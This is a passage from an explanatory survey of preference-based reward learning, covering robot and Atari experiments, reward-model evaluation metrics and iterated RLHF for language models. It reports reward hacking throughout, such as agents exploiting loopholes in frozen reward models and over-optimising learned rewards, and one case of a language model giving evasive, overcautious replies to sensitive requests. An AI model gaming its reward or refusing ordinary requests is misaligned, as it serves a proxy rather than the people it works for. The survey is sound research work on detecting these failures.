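The paper also reports significantly higher final returns on four tasks, but these tests seem to treat repeated evaluations of the same run as independent results. For example, QPA's return on the Quadruped walking task is 59 ± 138. Returns on this task can't be negative, so the averages of five runs could not vary that much around a mean of 59. R4 may well be the best of the five methods overall, but its lead over QPA on the walker could be due to chance.

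#### Robot arms with labels from an AI model

Katkuri and colleagues compared agents that learned from GPT-5.6 Luna's labels with a baseline they call "Oracle", most likely SAC trained on the environment's own reward. All agents trained for 100,000 steps. The baseline succeeded 86 per cent of the time at opening a drawer, 100 per cent at closing a door and 88 per cent at pressing a button. Agents trained on simple comparisons did slightly better than the baseline on the drawer but had less than half its success rate on the other two tasks. The best of the eight labelling methods they tried reached 54 per cent on the door and 45 per cent on the button.

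The AI model's labelling mistakes may explain much of this gap. The runs were also short, so agents that learn more slowly might have caught up with more training.

Nabail and colleagues trained agents for a million steps on robot-arm tasks. Averaged over training and over ten tasks, UBP2 succeeded 76 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for RUNE and 62 per cent for MRN, neither of which plans ahead. Their main comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward, so it shows which methods learn faster but not how large the gap to such an agent is.

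#### The gap and the spread together

The next table summarises the results that were published as numbers. It leaves out the near parity that Christiano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found, because they published those results only as learning curves. For R4, the ratio is the lower limit given above.

| Task | Labels | Agent steps | Final result relative to true reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
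| Nine Atari games (Ibarz and colleagues) | 6,800 scripted and 1,000 automatic comparisons | 50 million | 0.64 (median) | 0.04 to 1.25 between games |
| Six movement tasks, R4 (Kharyal and colleagues) | Scripted ratings, 10 or 20 per session | 1 or 2 million | At least 0.45 to 0.75 | Standard deviation of 61 to 224 points |
| Opening a drawer (Katkuri and colleagues) | 728 comparisons by an AI model | 100,000 | 1.03 | Standard error of 5 points (baseline 10) |
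| Closing a door (same) | 728 | 100,000 | 0.39 | 21 points (baseline 0) |
| Pressing a button (same) | 728 | 100,000 | 0.43 | 16 points (baseline 8) |

Training on labels can give very different results from run to run. On the door task, all five baseline runs ended with a success rate of 100 per cent. The runs with a learned reward averaged 39 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 46 points, so some must have closed the door most of the time and others hardly ever.

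Agents trained on labels should vary more from run to run than agents trained on the true reward. Both kinds differ in their random starting weights and in what they happen to try, but agents trained on labels also differ in which clips the labeller saw, and so in the reward they learned. This variation matters more with human labellers, because each new run needs labels for its own clips. A user can reuse the old labels to start the next run, but a failed run still wastes much of the labellers' time.

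### Labels from people and labels from a script

Most of these results come from scripted teachers. Researchers have to train agents on both scripted and human labels to measure how much the results overstate what human teachers would achieve.

On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, so in the worst case 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 scripted ones. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels gave results similar to those from 3,300 scripted ones.

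Human labels did better in two cases. On the Ant task, they significantly outperformed scripted labels, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars. The agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the real score with the same algorithm, and roughly matched DQN, also trained on the real score.

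These exceptions don't show that people are better judges. On the Ant task, the instructions gave people a hint that the script lacked. In Enduro, the learning algorithm was part of the reason scripted labels did worse, since Ibarz and colleagues' DQN agents learned the game well from such labels.

In their own comparison, which included demonstrations, human labels were better only in Beamrider. Performance was similar in most of the nine games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and Ibarz and colleagues identified two reasons for the poor results:

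- **Mistakes.** Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were wrong. When the researchers added errors at these rates to scripted labels, most games suffered little, but performance in Montezuma's Revenge fell considerably.
- **Different goals.** In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers punished deaths, which cost no points in the game, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. It was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent to let the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

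The labellers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour that earned a high predicted reward.

The evidence on human labels is limited. Christiano and colleagues had only one run per task with human labels, so a difference on any single task could be due to chance. One of them also supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. Across both studies, however, scripted labels usually did at least as well as human ones, so results with an error-free scripted teacher are a somewhat optimistic estimate of what the same number of human labels would achieve.

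### How a learned reward can beat the true one

Surprisingly, a reward model fitted to 1,400 labels could train a better agent than the reward that produced the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is due to *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards for progress towards a goal.

In Enduro, for example, the score gives an untrained agent little guidance. If the reward model also gives some reward for catching up with a car, the agent gets useful feedback much sooner. This can happen by accident, because reward models tend to reward whatever usually comes just before success. Labels based on regret, as in Knox and colleagues' theory, would have a similar effect.

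Shaping can also change which behaviour is best. It is safe if the agent has to pay back the extra reward whenever it loses the progress it was rewarded for. Let Φ(s) measure how promising a state is, and let each step from s to s′ earn an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a long run, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

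Every term except the one for the starting state cancels out. The agent can't change where it starts, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best. If the agent catches up with a car and then falls back, it loses the extra reward it gained.

A fixed bonus for every hit in Pong doesn't cancel in this way. The agent keeps the bonus even if it then lets the ball drop, so it can collect more by dropping the ball again. The usual way of fitting a reward model to comparisons doesn't ensure that the extra rewards cancel, so whether accidental shaping helps or harms depends on the task and the labels.

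Shaping may not fully explain the robot results. Christiano and colleagues point out that the learned rewards also differed in relative scale, and that their entropy bonus may have helped. Researchers could separate these causes by normalising the true reward in the same way and giving both agents the same bonus. If the agent trained on labels still learned faster, shaping would be the likelier reason.

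### When the true reward is the wrong yardstick

All these comparisons assume that the benchmark's reward describes what people want, which is not always true. When Lee and colleagues trained the walker on its standard reward, it achieved the maximum score by walking on only one leg, since nothing in the reward required it to use both.

Another walker, trained on 200 comparisons made by people, learned to walk more naturally, using both legs. If it had earned a slightly lower return than the first walker, this would have counted on a benchmark as a failure to match the true reward, although most people would consider it the better walker.

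Scripted labels can't correct this problem, because they come from the same reward. If hopping along on one leg earns the maximum true reward, a scripted teacher will also give it the top rating. A normalised return of 1.00 means that the agent has done as well as possible by that reward, even if its designers made mistakes in it.

Some tasks, such as backflips, have no score. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach their one-legged robot to do a backflip. Lee and colleagues taught the backflip with 50, and used 200 to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg. These numbers suggest that later methods need fewer labels, but they don't measure how much better the methods are, because the two groups used different labellers and had no common standard for a good backflip.

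For tasks like these, people who took no part in the labelling can watch clips of two trained agents, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. The same test makes sense on a benchmark, with the result reported next to the true return. If people prefer the agent with the lower return, as they might with the two walkers, the benchmark's reward needs correcting.

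## Testing the learned reward itself

An agent can do its task well even if its reward model is wrong about everything the agent doesn't do. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so nobody watching it would notice the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C instead of B.

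People labelled the behaviour of the *co-trained agent*, which also learned from a long series of reward models. A *fresh agent* starts from random weights and learns from only the last model in that series.

The learned reward has to be right only if someone wants to reuse it to train a different network, use a stronger algorithm or move to a new environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out that anyone who just needs a passable policy for the training environment can keep the agent and throw the reward model away. They argue that the method is then a way of learning a policy rather than a reward.

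The cheapest tests use stored labels and trajectories, while the most expensive one trains new agents.

### Agreement with the labels

Held-out labels require no work beyond setting them aside, and they show how often the reward model gives a higher score to the clip that the labeller preferred. However, they compare the same kinds of clips as the training labels. If no clip shows a walker crawling, neither set can reveal that the model gives crawling a high reward.

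A low loss can also be weak evidence of learning when most labels are ties. If 90 per cent of the labels are ties, the lowest possible loss is 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts a tie has a loss of 0.69, only 11 per cent higher.

This may explain a puzzling result from Ibarz and colleagues. Their reward models came close to the lowest possible training loss on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where ties were common. The loss was 50 to 100 per cent above the minimum on Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and higher still on Enduro. Yet when they trained new agents on frozen reward models, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were among the three games with severe failures, and Enduro was not. Accuracy is therefore worth reporting separately for the pairs in which the labeller picked a winner.

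### Plotting predicted against true reward

When an experiment has a known true reward, researchers can also compare the learned reward with it directly. They run the trained agent, cut its trajectories into stretches of equal length, total both rewards over each stretch and plot one total against the other. If the points lie on a rising straight line, the two rewards differ only in scale and offset over stretches of that length.

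Ibarz and colleagues made such plots for stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With scripted labels, the rewards lined up reasonably well in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. With human labels, the results varied:

- In Enduro, the rewards lined up well.
- In Q\*bert, the model missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but lined up well over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern.
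- In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the rewards did not line up, partly because the labellers wanted something other than points.

The plots help explain why an agent does badly. The reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the labellers may have made mistakes, or they may have had a different goal from the game's score. A good plot with scripted labels makes a poor fit to the labels an unlikely cause.

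A learned reward can closely match the true reward over long stretches and still get the timing wrong. If the model gives a reward slightly too early, the total over 1,000 steps may still be right, but an agent may learn to trigger the early reward repeatedly without completing the behaviour that should earn it. Ibarz and colleagues blame this kind of imprecision for exploitation in some games.

The points also come only from the trained agent's own play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on scripted labels matched the true reward well on such play, but a new agent still learned to exploit a frozen model.

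### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can look very different and still lead to the same best policy, for example if one includes the kind of shaping that cancels out over a run. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that ignores such differences. The program first removes any shaping from each reward by calculating

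C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm.

Here m(s) is the average reward for a random action and a random next state from s, and m is the average of m(s) over all states. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together exactly, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites.

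Suppose a walker is either upright or fallen, and the true reward is 1 for each step that ends upright. The learned reward instead gives 10 for getting up and −10 for falling. With γ = 0.9, the adjustment produces these values:

| Transition | True reward | Learned reward | Either reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright to upright | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Upright to fallen | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
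| Fallen to upright | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Fallen to fallen | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The learned reward for getting up is 10. The average learned reward is 5 from the fallen state, −5 from the upright state and 0 overall, so the adjusted value is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Before the adjustment, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38. Afterwards the distance is 0, which is right because the walker learns to get up and stay up with either reward.

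Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward:

loss of return ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the chosen set. If the set leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the guarantee fails. The guarantee is also loose, because with γ = 0.99 the limit is at least 1,600‖R‖ times the distance.

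A large distance doesn't prove that the learned reward will train a bad agent. In an environment where actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return, whatever the reward. McKinney and colleagues saw a milder case on a 10 × 10 grid, where the EPIC distance began to rise once the co-trained agent had trained for over 400,000 steps, but new agents trained on the learned reward did not get noticeably worse.

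EPIC is harder to use with reward models than with written formulas. Its averages include random jumps between states, such as from lying down to mid-stride in one step. No labelled clip shows such a jump, so the model's output for it is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of inaccurate values. Its alternative uses only transitions that can happen, but this requires information about how the environment works.

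These distances also require the true reward, which is usually available only in benchmarks. For real tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models that came from different methods or data. If many are close together, they are more likely to be right. However, models fitted to the same clips can share the same mistake.

### Comparing rankings of trajectories

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that needs only a person's judgements. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares the person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by learned return. It is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

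coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the learned ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a person ranks five walker trajectories from best to worst as A, B, C, D, E, and the reward model gives them returns of 60, 70, 40, 20 and 30. The model reverses two of the ten pairs, A with B and D with E, so P is 8, Q is 2 and the coefficient is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If the model instead gave D and E the same return, P would still be 8, but Q and X would both be 1, and the coefficient would rise to 7 / √(10 × 9) = 0.74.

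The coefficient weights both reversals equally, but the first matters more when an agent maximises the reward, because the agent would learn to behave like B instead of A. With no ties, a coefficient of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80 per cent of pairs. If it came from 100 separate pairs, its standard error would be about 0.08, so detecting small differences between models requires many pairs.

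Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for trajectories that never end, shaping doesn't change their order if they all have the same distribution of starting states. Clips cut from the middle of a run start in different states, so shaping can change their order even when it doesn't change the best policy. Whole runs from a common start are therefore better for testing a learned reward.

There is some evidence that the coefficient helps people choose rewards that train good agents. In a test with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that seeing it made them 41 per cent more successful at picking such a reward. In later work on Soft-TAC, they asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent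 otherwise. However, the two groups had only six and five people, and the rewards were simple formulas, which can go wrong in fewer ways than a neural network.

#### Scores for five reward-learning methods

Kharyal and colleagues calculated the coefficient between the learned and true rewards for five methods. The table lists each coefficient next to the co-trained agent's average final return.

| Method | Walker, walking | Cheetah, running | Humanoid, standing |
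|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.47 (246) | 0.88 (464) | 0.35 (30) |
| SURF | 0.54 (367) | 0.84 (496) | 0.16 (5) |
| QPA | 0.65 (627) | 0.81 (502) | 0.15 (6) |
| Earlier rating method | 0.26 (77) | 0.02 (111) | −0.01 (5) |
| R4 | 0.72 (737) | 0.60 (748) | 0.63 (537) |

On the walker, the methods rank in the same order by score and by return. On Cheetah, R4 trained the best agent but had only the fourth-best score, well behind PEBBLE. A reward model can therefore train a good agent and still rank trajectories less accurately than another method's model.

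The scores are also hard to compare because each reward model is tested on trajectories from its own agent's training. An agent that progresses from falling to running produces many pairs that are easy to order, while one that never improves produces mostly pairs that are close in quality. Testing all five reward models on the same trajectories would be fairer.

#### When easy pairs hide a flawed reward

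Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of trajectories matters in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. They took the true reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and made worse versions by adding a small or large bonus for keeping the body at a certain height, an unrelated goal. They then compared 50 trajectories from an expert agent with 50 from a half-trained one.

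| Reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Wang's measure |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| With harmless shaping | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| With a small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| With a large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Random | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The coefficient did not detect either bonus, because the expert was so much better than the half-trained agent that it won every pair even with the large bonus. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that fills the gap between the two agents with 20 policies of gradually increasing skill, built from the two sets of trajectories, and checks whether the reward ranks them in order. Including trajectories of similar quality in the test set helps the simpler coefficient in the same way.

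Wang and colleagues also tested STARC, a later metric related to EPIC that should ignore harmless shaping. But it gave the shaped reward a worse score than the one with the small bonus.

Their own measure depends on a good estimate of the expert's value function, and they acknowledge that a high score is valid only for behaviour the trajectories cover. Every test on stored trajectories has this limit, because an agent in training can behave in ways the stored trajectories don't include.

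### Training a fresh agent

The most direct test is to freeze the reward model and train a fresh agent on it. This needs no new labels, but it takes as much training as the original run, which was 50 million steps per agent in Ibarz's Atari experiments. It is best to train several agents with the same algorithm and settings as before, because a single agent may succeed or fail by luck. If the true reward is known, a control agent trained on it shows whether these settings work at all.

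A bad fresh agent doesn't prove that the reward model is wrong. As Gleave's and Wang's groups both point out, the learning algorithm may simply have failed to maximise a good reward. To tell the difference, researchers can use the frozen model to score trajectories from both the fresh and the co-trained agent:

| Fresh agent's behaviour | Fresh agent's predicted return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
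| Worse | Lower than the co-trained agent's | The fresh agent hasn't managed to maximise the learned reward |
| Worse | As high or higher | The reward model prefers bad behaviour |
| As good | About the same | The reward model works for this algorithm and environment |

On a task without a score, a blind comparison of clips can settle whether the fresh agent's behaviour is worse.

#### More training can leave a worse reward

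McKinney and colleagues ran this test on HalfCheetah with a scripted teacher. They added the robot's position to its observations so that the reward model had all the information needed to compute the true reward. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The settings differed only in the co-trained agent's total training, which ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran the whole loop ten times and trained five fresh agents on each finished reward model, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

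With more practice between labelling rounds, the co-trained agents earned higher true returns, but the fresh agents earned lower ones. Someone who checked only the co-trained agents would have chosen the longest practice period and ended up with the reward model least able to train a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that good clips displaced bad ones in the labelled data. In an example run with 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips had high true rewards, while in one with 1 million, the clips covered the range more evenly. Suppose the agent needs 400,000 steps to learn to run. With 1 million steps over 50 rounds, each round lasts 20,000 steps, so 20 rounds cover this learning period and supply 800 comparisons. With 8 million steps, each round lasts 160,000 steps, so only two or three rounds, or about 100 comparisons, cover it. The model may then learn to distinguish one fast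 run from another but give poor guidance to a new agent that is still falling over.

This explanation is plausible but untested. McKinney and colleagues did not, for example, add bad clips to the labels from the longest runs to see whether fresh agents recovered. The agent's extra practice against each version of the reward model might also have contributed.

Results with offline feedback fit the explanation. Kharyal and colleagues fitted reward models to scripted ratings, using equal numbers of trajectories from every class, from worst to best, and then trained new agents on the finished models. The average return on HalfCheetah was 3,638 with R4's loss but only 1,746 with the earlier rating loss and the same trajectories, so good coverage isn't enough if the model is fitted badly.

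When feedback is collected during training, a sensible precaution is to label often while the agent is still improving and to keep those early labels, even if newer ones are more useful to the agent being trained alongside the reward.

#### How an ensemble removed false rewards

McKinney and colleagues also studied a simpler environment, a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. The co-trained agents spent most of their time there, so few labelled clips showed the outside half. After training, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training new agents by trial and error. This is a strict test because such a policy will find almost any false reward on the grid.

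Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the co-trained agents, and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its co-trained agent. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the co-trained agents, so evaluating only those agents would not have shown its benefit.

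The ensemble helped because the networks made different mistakes in the outside half. Suppose the highest true reward is 10, and a network's outputs for 200 unlabelled cells vary at random around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The highest output will typically be around 14, so the new policy will head for that cell. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 5 / √5 ≈ 2.2 and the typical highest output to about 6, so the inside half remains more attractive. The benefit is smaller if the networks make the same mistakes, which is likely when they train on the same labels.

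The HalfCheetah experiments used a single network, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have helped. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that what works in them may not work on a larger scale. On the smaller 10 × 10 grid, longer training did not significantly harm the new policies, possibly because the agent either learned the task completely or failed to explore. The evidence for the effect of longer training therefore comes from one robot and one learning algorithm.

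#### Exploitation of a frozen reward

Ibarz and colleagues ran an earlier test on their nine Atari games. They took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

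In these three games, the agent found a loophole in the reward model, and the predicted reward then rose sharply while the true score collapsed. McKinney and colleagues suspect a different failure in HalfCheetah, where the fresh agent may lack guidance from the beginning. Learning curves can help distinguish the two, since an agent that improves and then gets worse has probably found a loophole. Stopping training early would hide that problem without fixing the reward.

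All three games are hard to explore, and ties are common in at least two of them, so the labels contain little information about what earns points. This lack of information makes loopholes more likely, but Ibarz and colleagues did not test whether it caused the failures.

They concluded that training the agent and the reward model together is not inherently a problem and can help, because new labels can close loopholes as the agent finds them.

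### What accuracy can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study mathematically when an accurate reward model leads to a good policy. They measure the model's error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward. The average is taken over the *data distribution* D, which is the share of the data made up by each state-action pair. A policy's regret is the fraction of the possible return that it loses, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

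They call a data distribution *safe* for an error ε and a regret L if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with a regret below L. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper includes these results for agents that fully maximise the learned reward:

1. If the data include every state and action, some error level above zero is low enough to guarantee a regret below L.
2. An error is low enough if ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest share in D) × L.
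3. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and the states and actions it uses make up less than ε of the data, the distribution is unsafe.
4. If there are at least 1/ε such bad policies, and no two of them share any state and action, every possible data distribution is unsafe.

A small example shows why a low average error can be misleading. Suppose a walker picks one gait and keeps to it forever.

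| Gait | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffle | 29% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crawl | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the reward model looks 98 per cent accurate. But the agent will crawl, which is the worst it can do, and its regret is 1.

In this example, the terms for γ and the two ranges cancel out, and the second result becomes ε < 0.01 × L / √2. This formula guarantees a regret below 0.5 only if the error is below 0.0035, although any error below 0.01 would be enough. If crawling made up only 0.01 per cent of the data, both limits would be 100 times smaller. A real walker has a huge number of states and movements, most of which hardly ever appear in the labelled clips, so no realistic amount of training would reach the required accuracy.

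The fourth result means better data can't always solve the problem. Suppose the average error can be as high as 0.02 and there are 50 completely separate bad gaits. Even if the designer collects equal amounts of data on all of them, each can make up at most 2 per cent of the data. A reward model can then be wrong about one gait and right about everything else, and still stay within that limit.

Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when the agent is penalized for moving away from a reference policy. They also derived an exact test for whether a distribution is safe, but it requires the true reward and full knowledge of the environment, so it is practical only for toy problems.

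These are worst-case results, so a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model could fit it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. That likelihood matters in practice. In McKinney's grid, averaging five networks made harmful errors much rarer with the same kind of data. The theorems therefore don't predict how often agents will fail, but they do show that a low error on held-out labels isn't sufficient proof that a reward is safe to maximise.

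### How far continued labelling helps

The theorems assume a fixed data distribution, but online feedback changes it. Once the walker in the example starts to crawl, crawling soon makes up far more than 1 per cent of the new clips. Labels can then correct the reward for crawling, as long as some pairs compare crawling with striding. If all the recent clips show crawling, the program needs to pair some of them with stored clips of striding.

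Each correction removes only an error the agent has already found. The refit may create another error elsewhere, and the labeller does not check the last refit. Fluri's results neither prove nor rule out that repeated correction eventually produces a good policy. Even if it does, the final reward model may still mislead a new agent trained on it from scratch.

A designer who needs a reusable reward can extend the loop to new agents. After the first agent has finished, the program freezes the reward model and trains a fresh agent on it. People then label clips from the fresh agent's whole run, including its early failures and any loophole it finds, and the program refits the model to all the labels. This repeats with new agents until several in a row behave well. The procedure would provide labels both for the early stages of learning and for the behaviour that a frozen reward encourages.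 Neither Ibarz's group nor McKinney's tried it, so the number of cycles needed is unknown.

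## The same loop with language models

Developers of language models have tried something close to this procedure, often training each round's policy from another copy of the original one.

### How the terms match

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The parts of the loop correspond as follows:

| Robots and games | Language models |
|---|---|
| Observation | The user's prompt and the text written so far |
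| Action | The next token |
| Trajectory | A complete response, or an agent's whole work session |
| Segment shown to the labeller | Usually the complete response |
| Comparison | A choice between two responses to the same prompt |
| Fresh agent | A new copy of the starting policy |

The reward model normally gives one score to the complete response, so nobody has to choose a clip length.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a system that falls between games and chatbots. People asked an agent, already trained by imitation, to build towers from particular objects or in particular places. The researchers labelled 55,000 of these episodes, fitted a reward model and trained the agent on it. They then collected feedback on the improved agent, added it to the old data and repeated the process once.

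A language model can already write fluent answers when the loop begins, so its first responses are worth comparing without a separate exploration phase. Exploration can still be a problem later, because developers mostly rely on the policy's own randomness for variety. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that random sampling may never produce the best response if the policy gives it a very low probability.

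Developers also want to preserve what the model already does well, so they penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting one. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses y. Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to a response, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy. KL is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. Suppose the reference policy gives either of two answers half the time, and the reward model scores answer A one point higher than B. With β = 1, the best policy chooses A 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, it almost always chooses A.

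Finally, the loop runs for far fewer rounds with language models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that updating a large model is expensive, so developers do it rarely and collect a large batch of labels each time. The most detailed study of this loop with language models used four rounds, compared with 500 for Ibarz's Atari agents.

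### Anthropic's weekly refits

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic ran the loop in roughly weekly rounds. (These are not the Bai and colleagues who developed STAR.) Crowdworkers chatted with the latest models and compared two responses at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the existing ones and used the combined data to train new reward models, then new policies.

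Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied. To keep the comparisons informative, the researchers let crowdworkers use several versions of the model at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

Another experiment tested whether newer labels helped when the number of labels stayed the same. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The other learned from about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This agrees with the results from robots and games, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of picking the best responses.

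Labels that covered mainly bad behaviour caused a problem similar to the one in Pong. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful replies had chosen the *more* harmful of two responses. From these labels the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looked like, so an evasive answer was enough for a high score. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

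Language-model researchers call this kind of reward exploitation *overoptimisation*. Bai and colleagues tested for it without new labels. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy on one model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both models share, but it would be just as easy to run on a robot.

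The KL penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation in these experiments. Its weight was 0.001 and the KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, so it subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A reward difference of 0.1 raises the chance of winning a comparison only from 50 to 52.5 per cent under the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Do developers still refit the reward model?

Meta used a similar process for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. Meta started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons, kept using them throughout and collected about 1.4 million more, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated rounds effective but expensive and time-consuming.

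Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) write in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that leading developers have moved to periodically retraining the reward model. But the papers they cite are from 2022 and 2023, which is too old to establish what developers do now.

Some tasks don't need a reward model. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a calculation gives the right answer, and the policy can train directly on the result. A person or another model still has to judge tone and helpfulness.

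### Four rounds against a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied the loop in detail in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the responses in place of people and also scored the finished policies, much as the true reward does in a robot experiment. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the labels had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

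In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting weights, then trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They tested the policies on 2,000 other instructions and repeated most settings eight times.

With a single round, overoptimisation was severe. Once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, its gold score fell sharply and became negative. The penalty couldn't prevent this because, with a weight of 0.0001, it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at that distance. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the learned and gold rewards, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

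The researchers varied three parts of the loop. They published the scores as curves, so the table describes the effects in words.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | All rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; latest round only | Using all the labels gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample was slightly better than the latest round only. |
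| Reward for the policy | Latest model; average or lowest score from all rounds' models; one model with averaged weights | With 70 million parameters, combining models brought no clear gain over the latest one. With 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to the results from using all the labels. |
| Starting point of the policy | Original policy; latest policy; a point between the previous start and the latest policy | The original policy was the most robust. Starting from the latest policy gave average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. The point in between improved steadily but didn't catch up. |

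Using all the labels probably helped mainly because there were more of them. By the fourth round, the reward model had 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 for the other two options. The fixed-size sample also included every round, yet it did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. Old labels are therefore worth keeping if the reward model can train on the whole set, but there is less reason to replace new labels with old ones.

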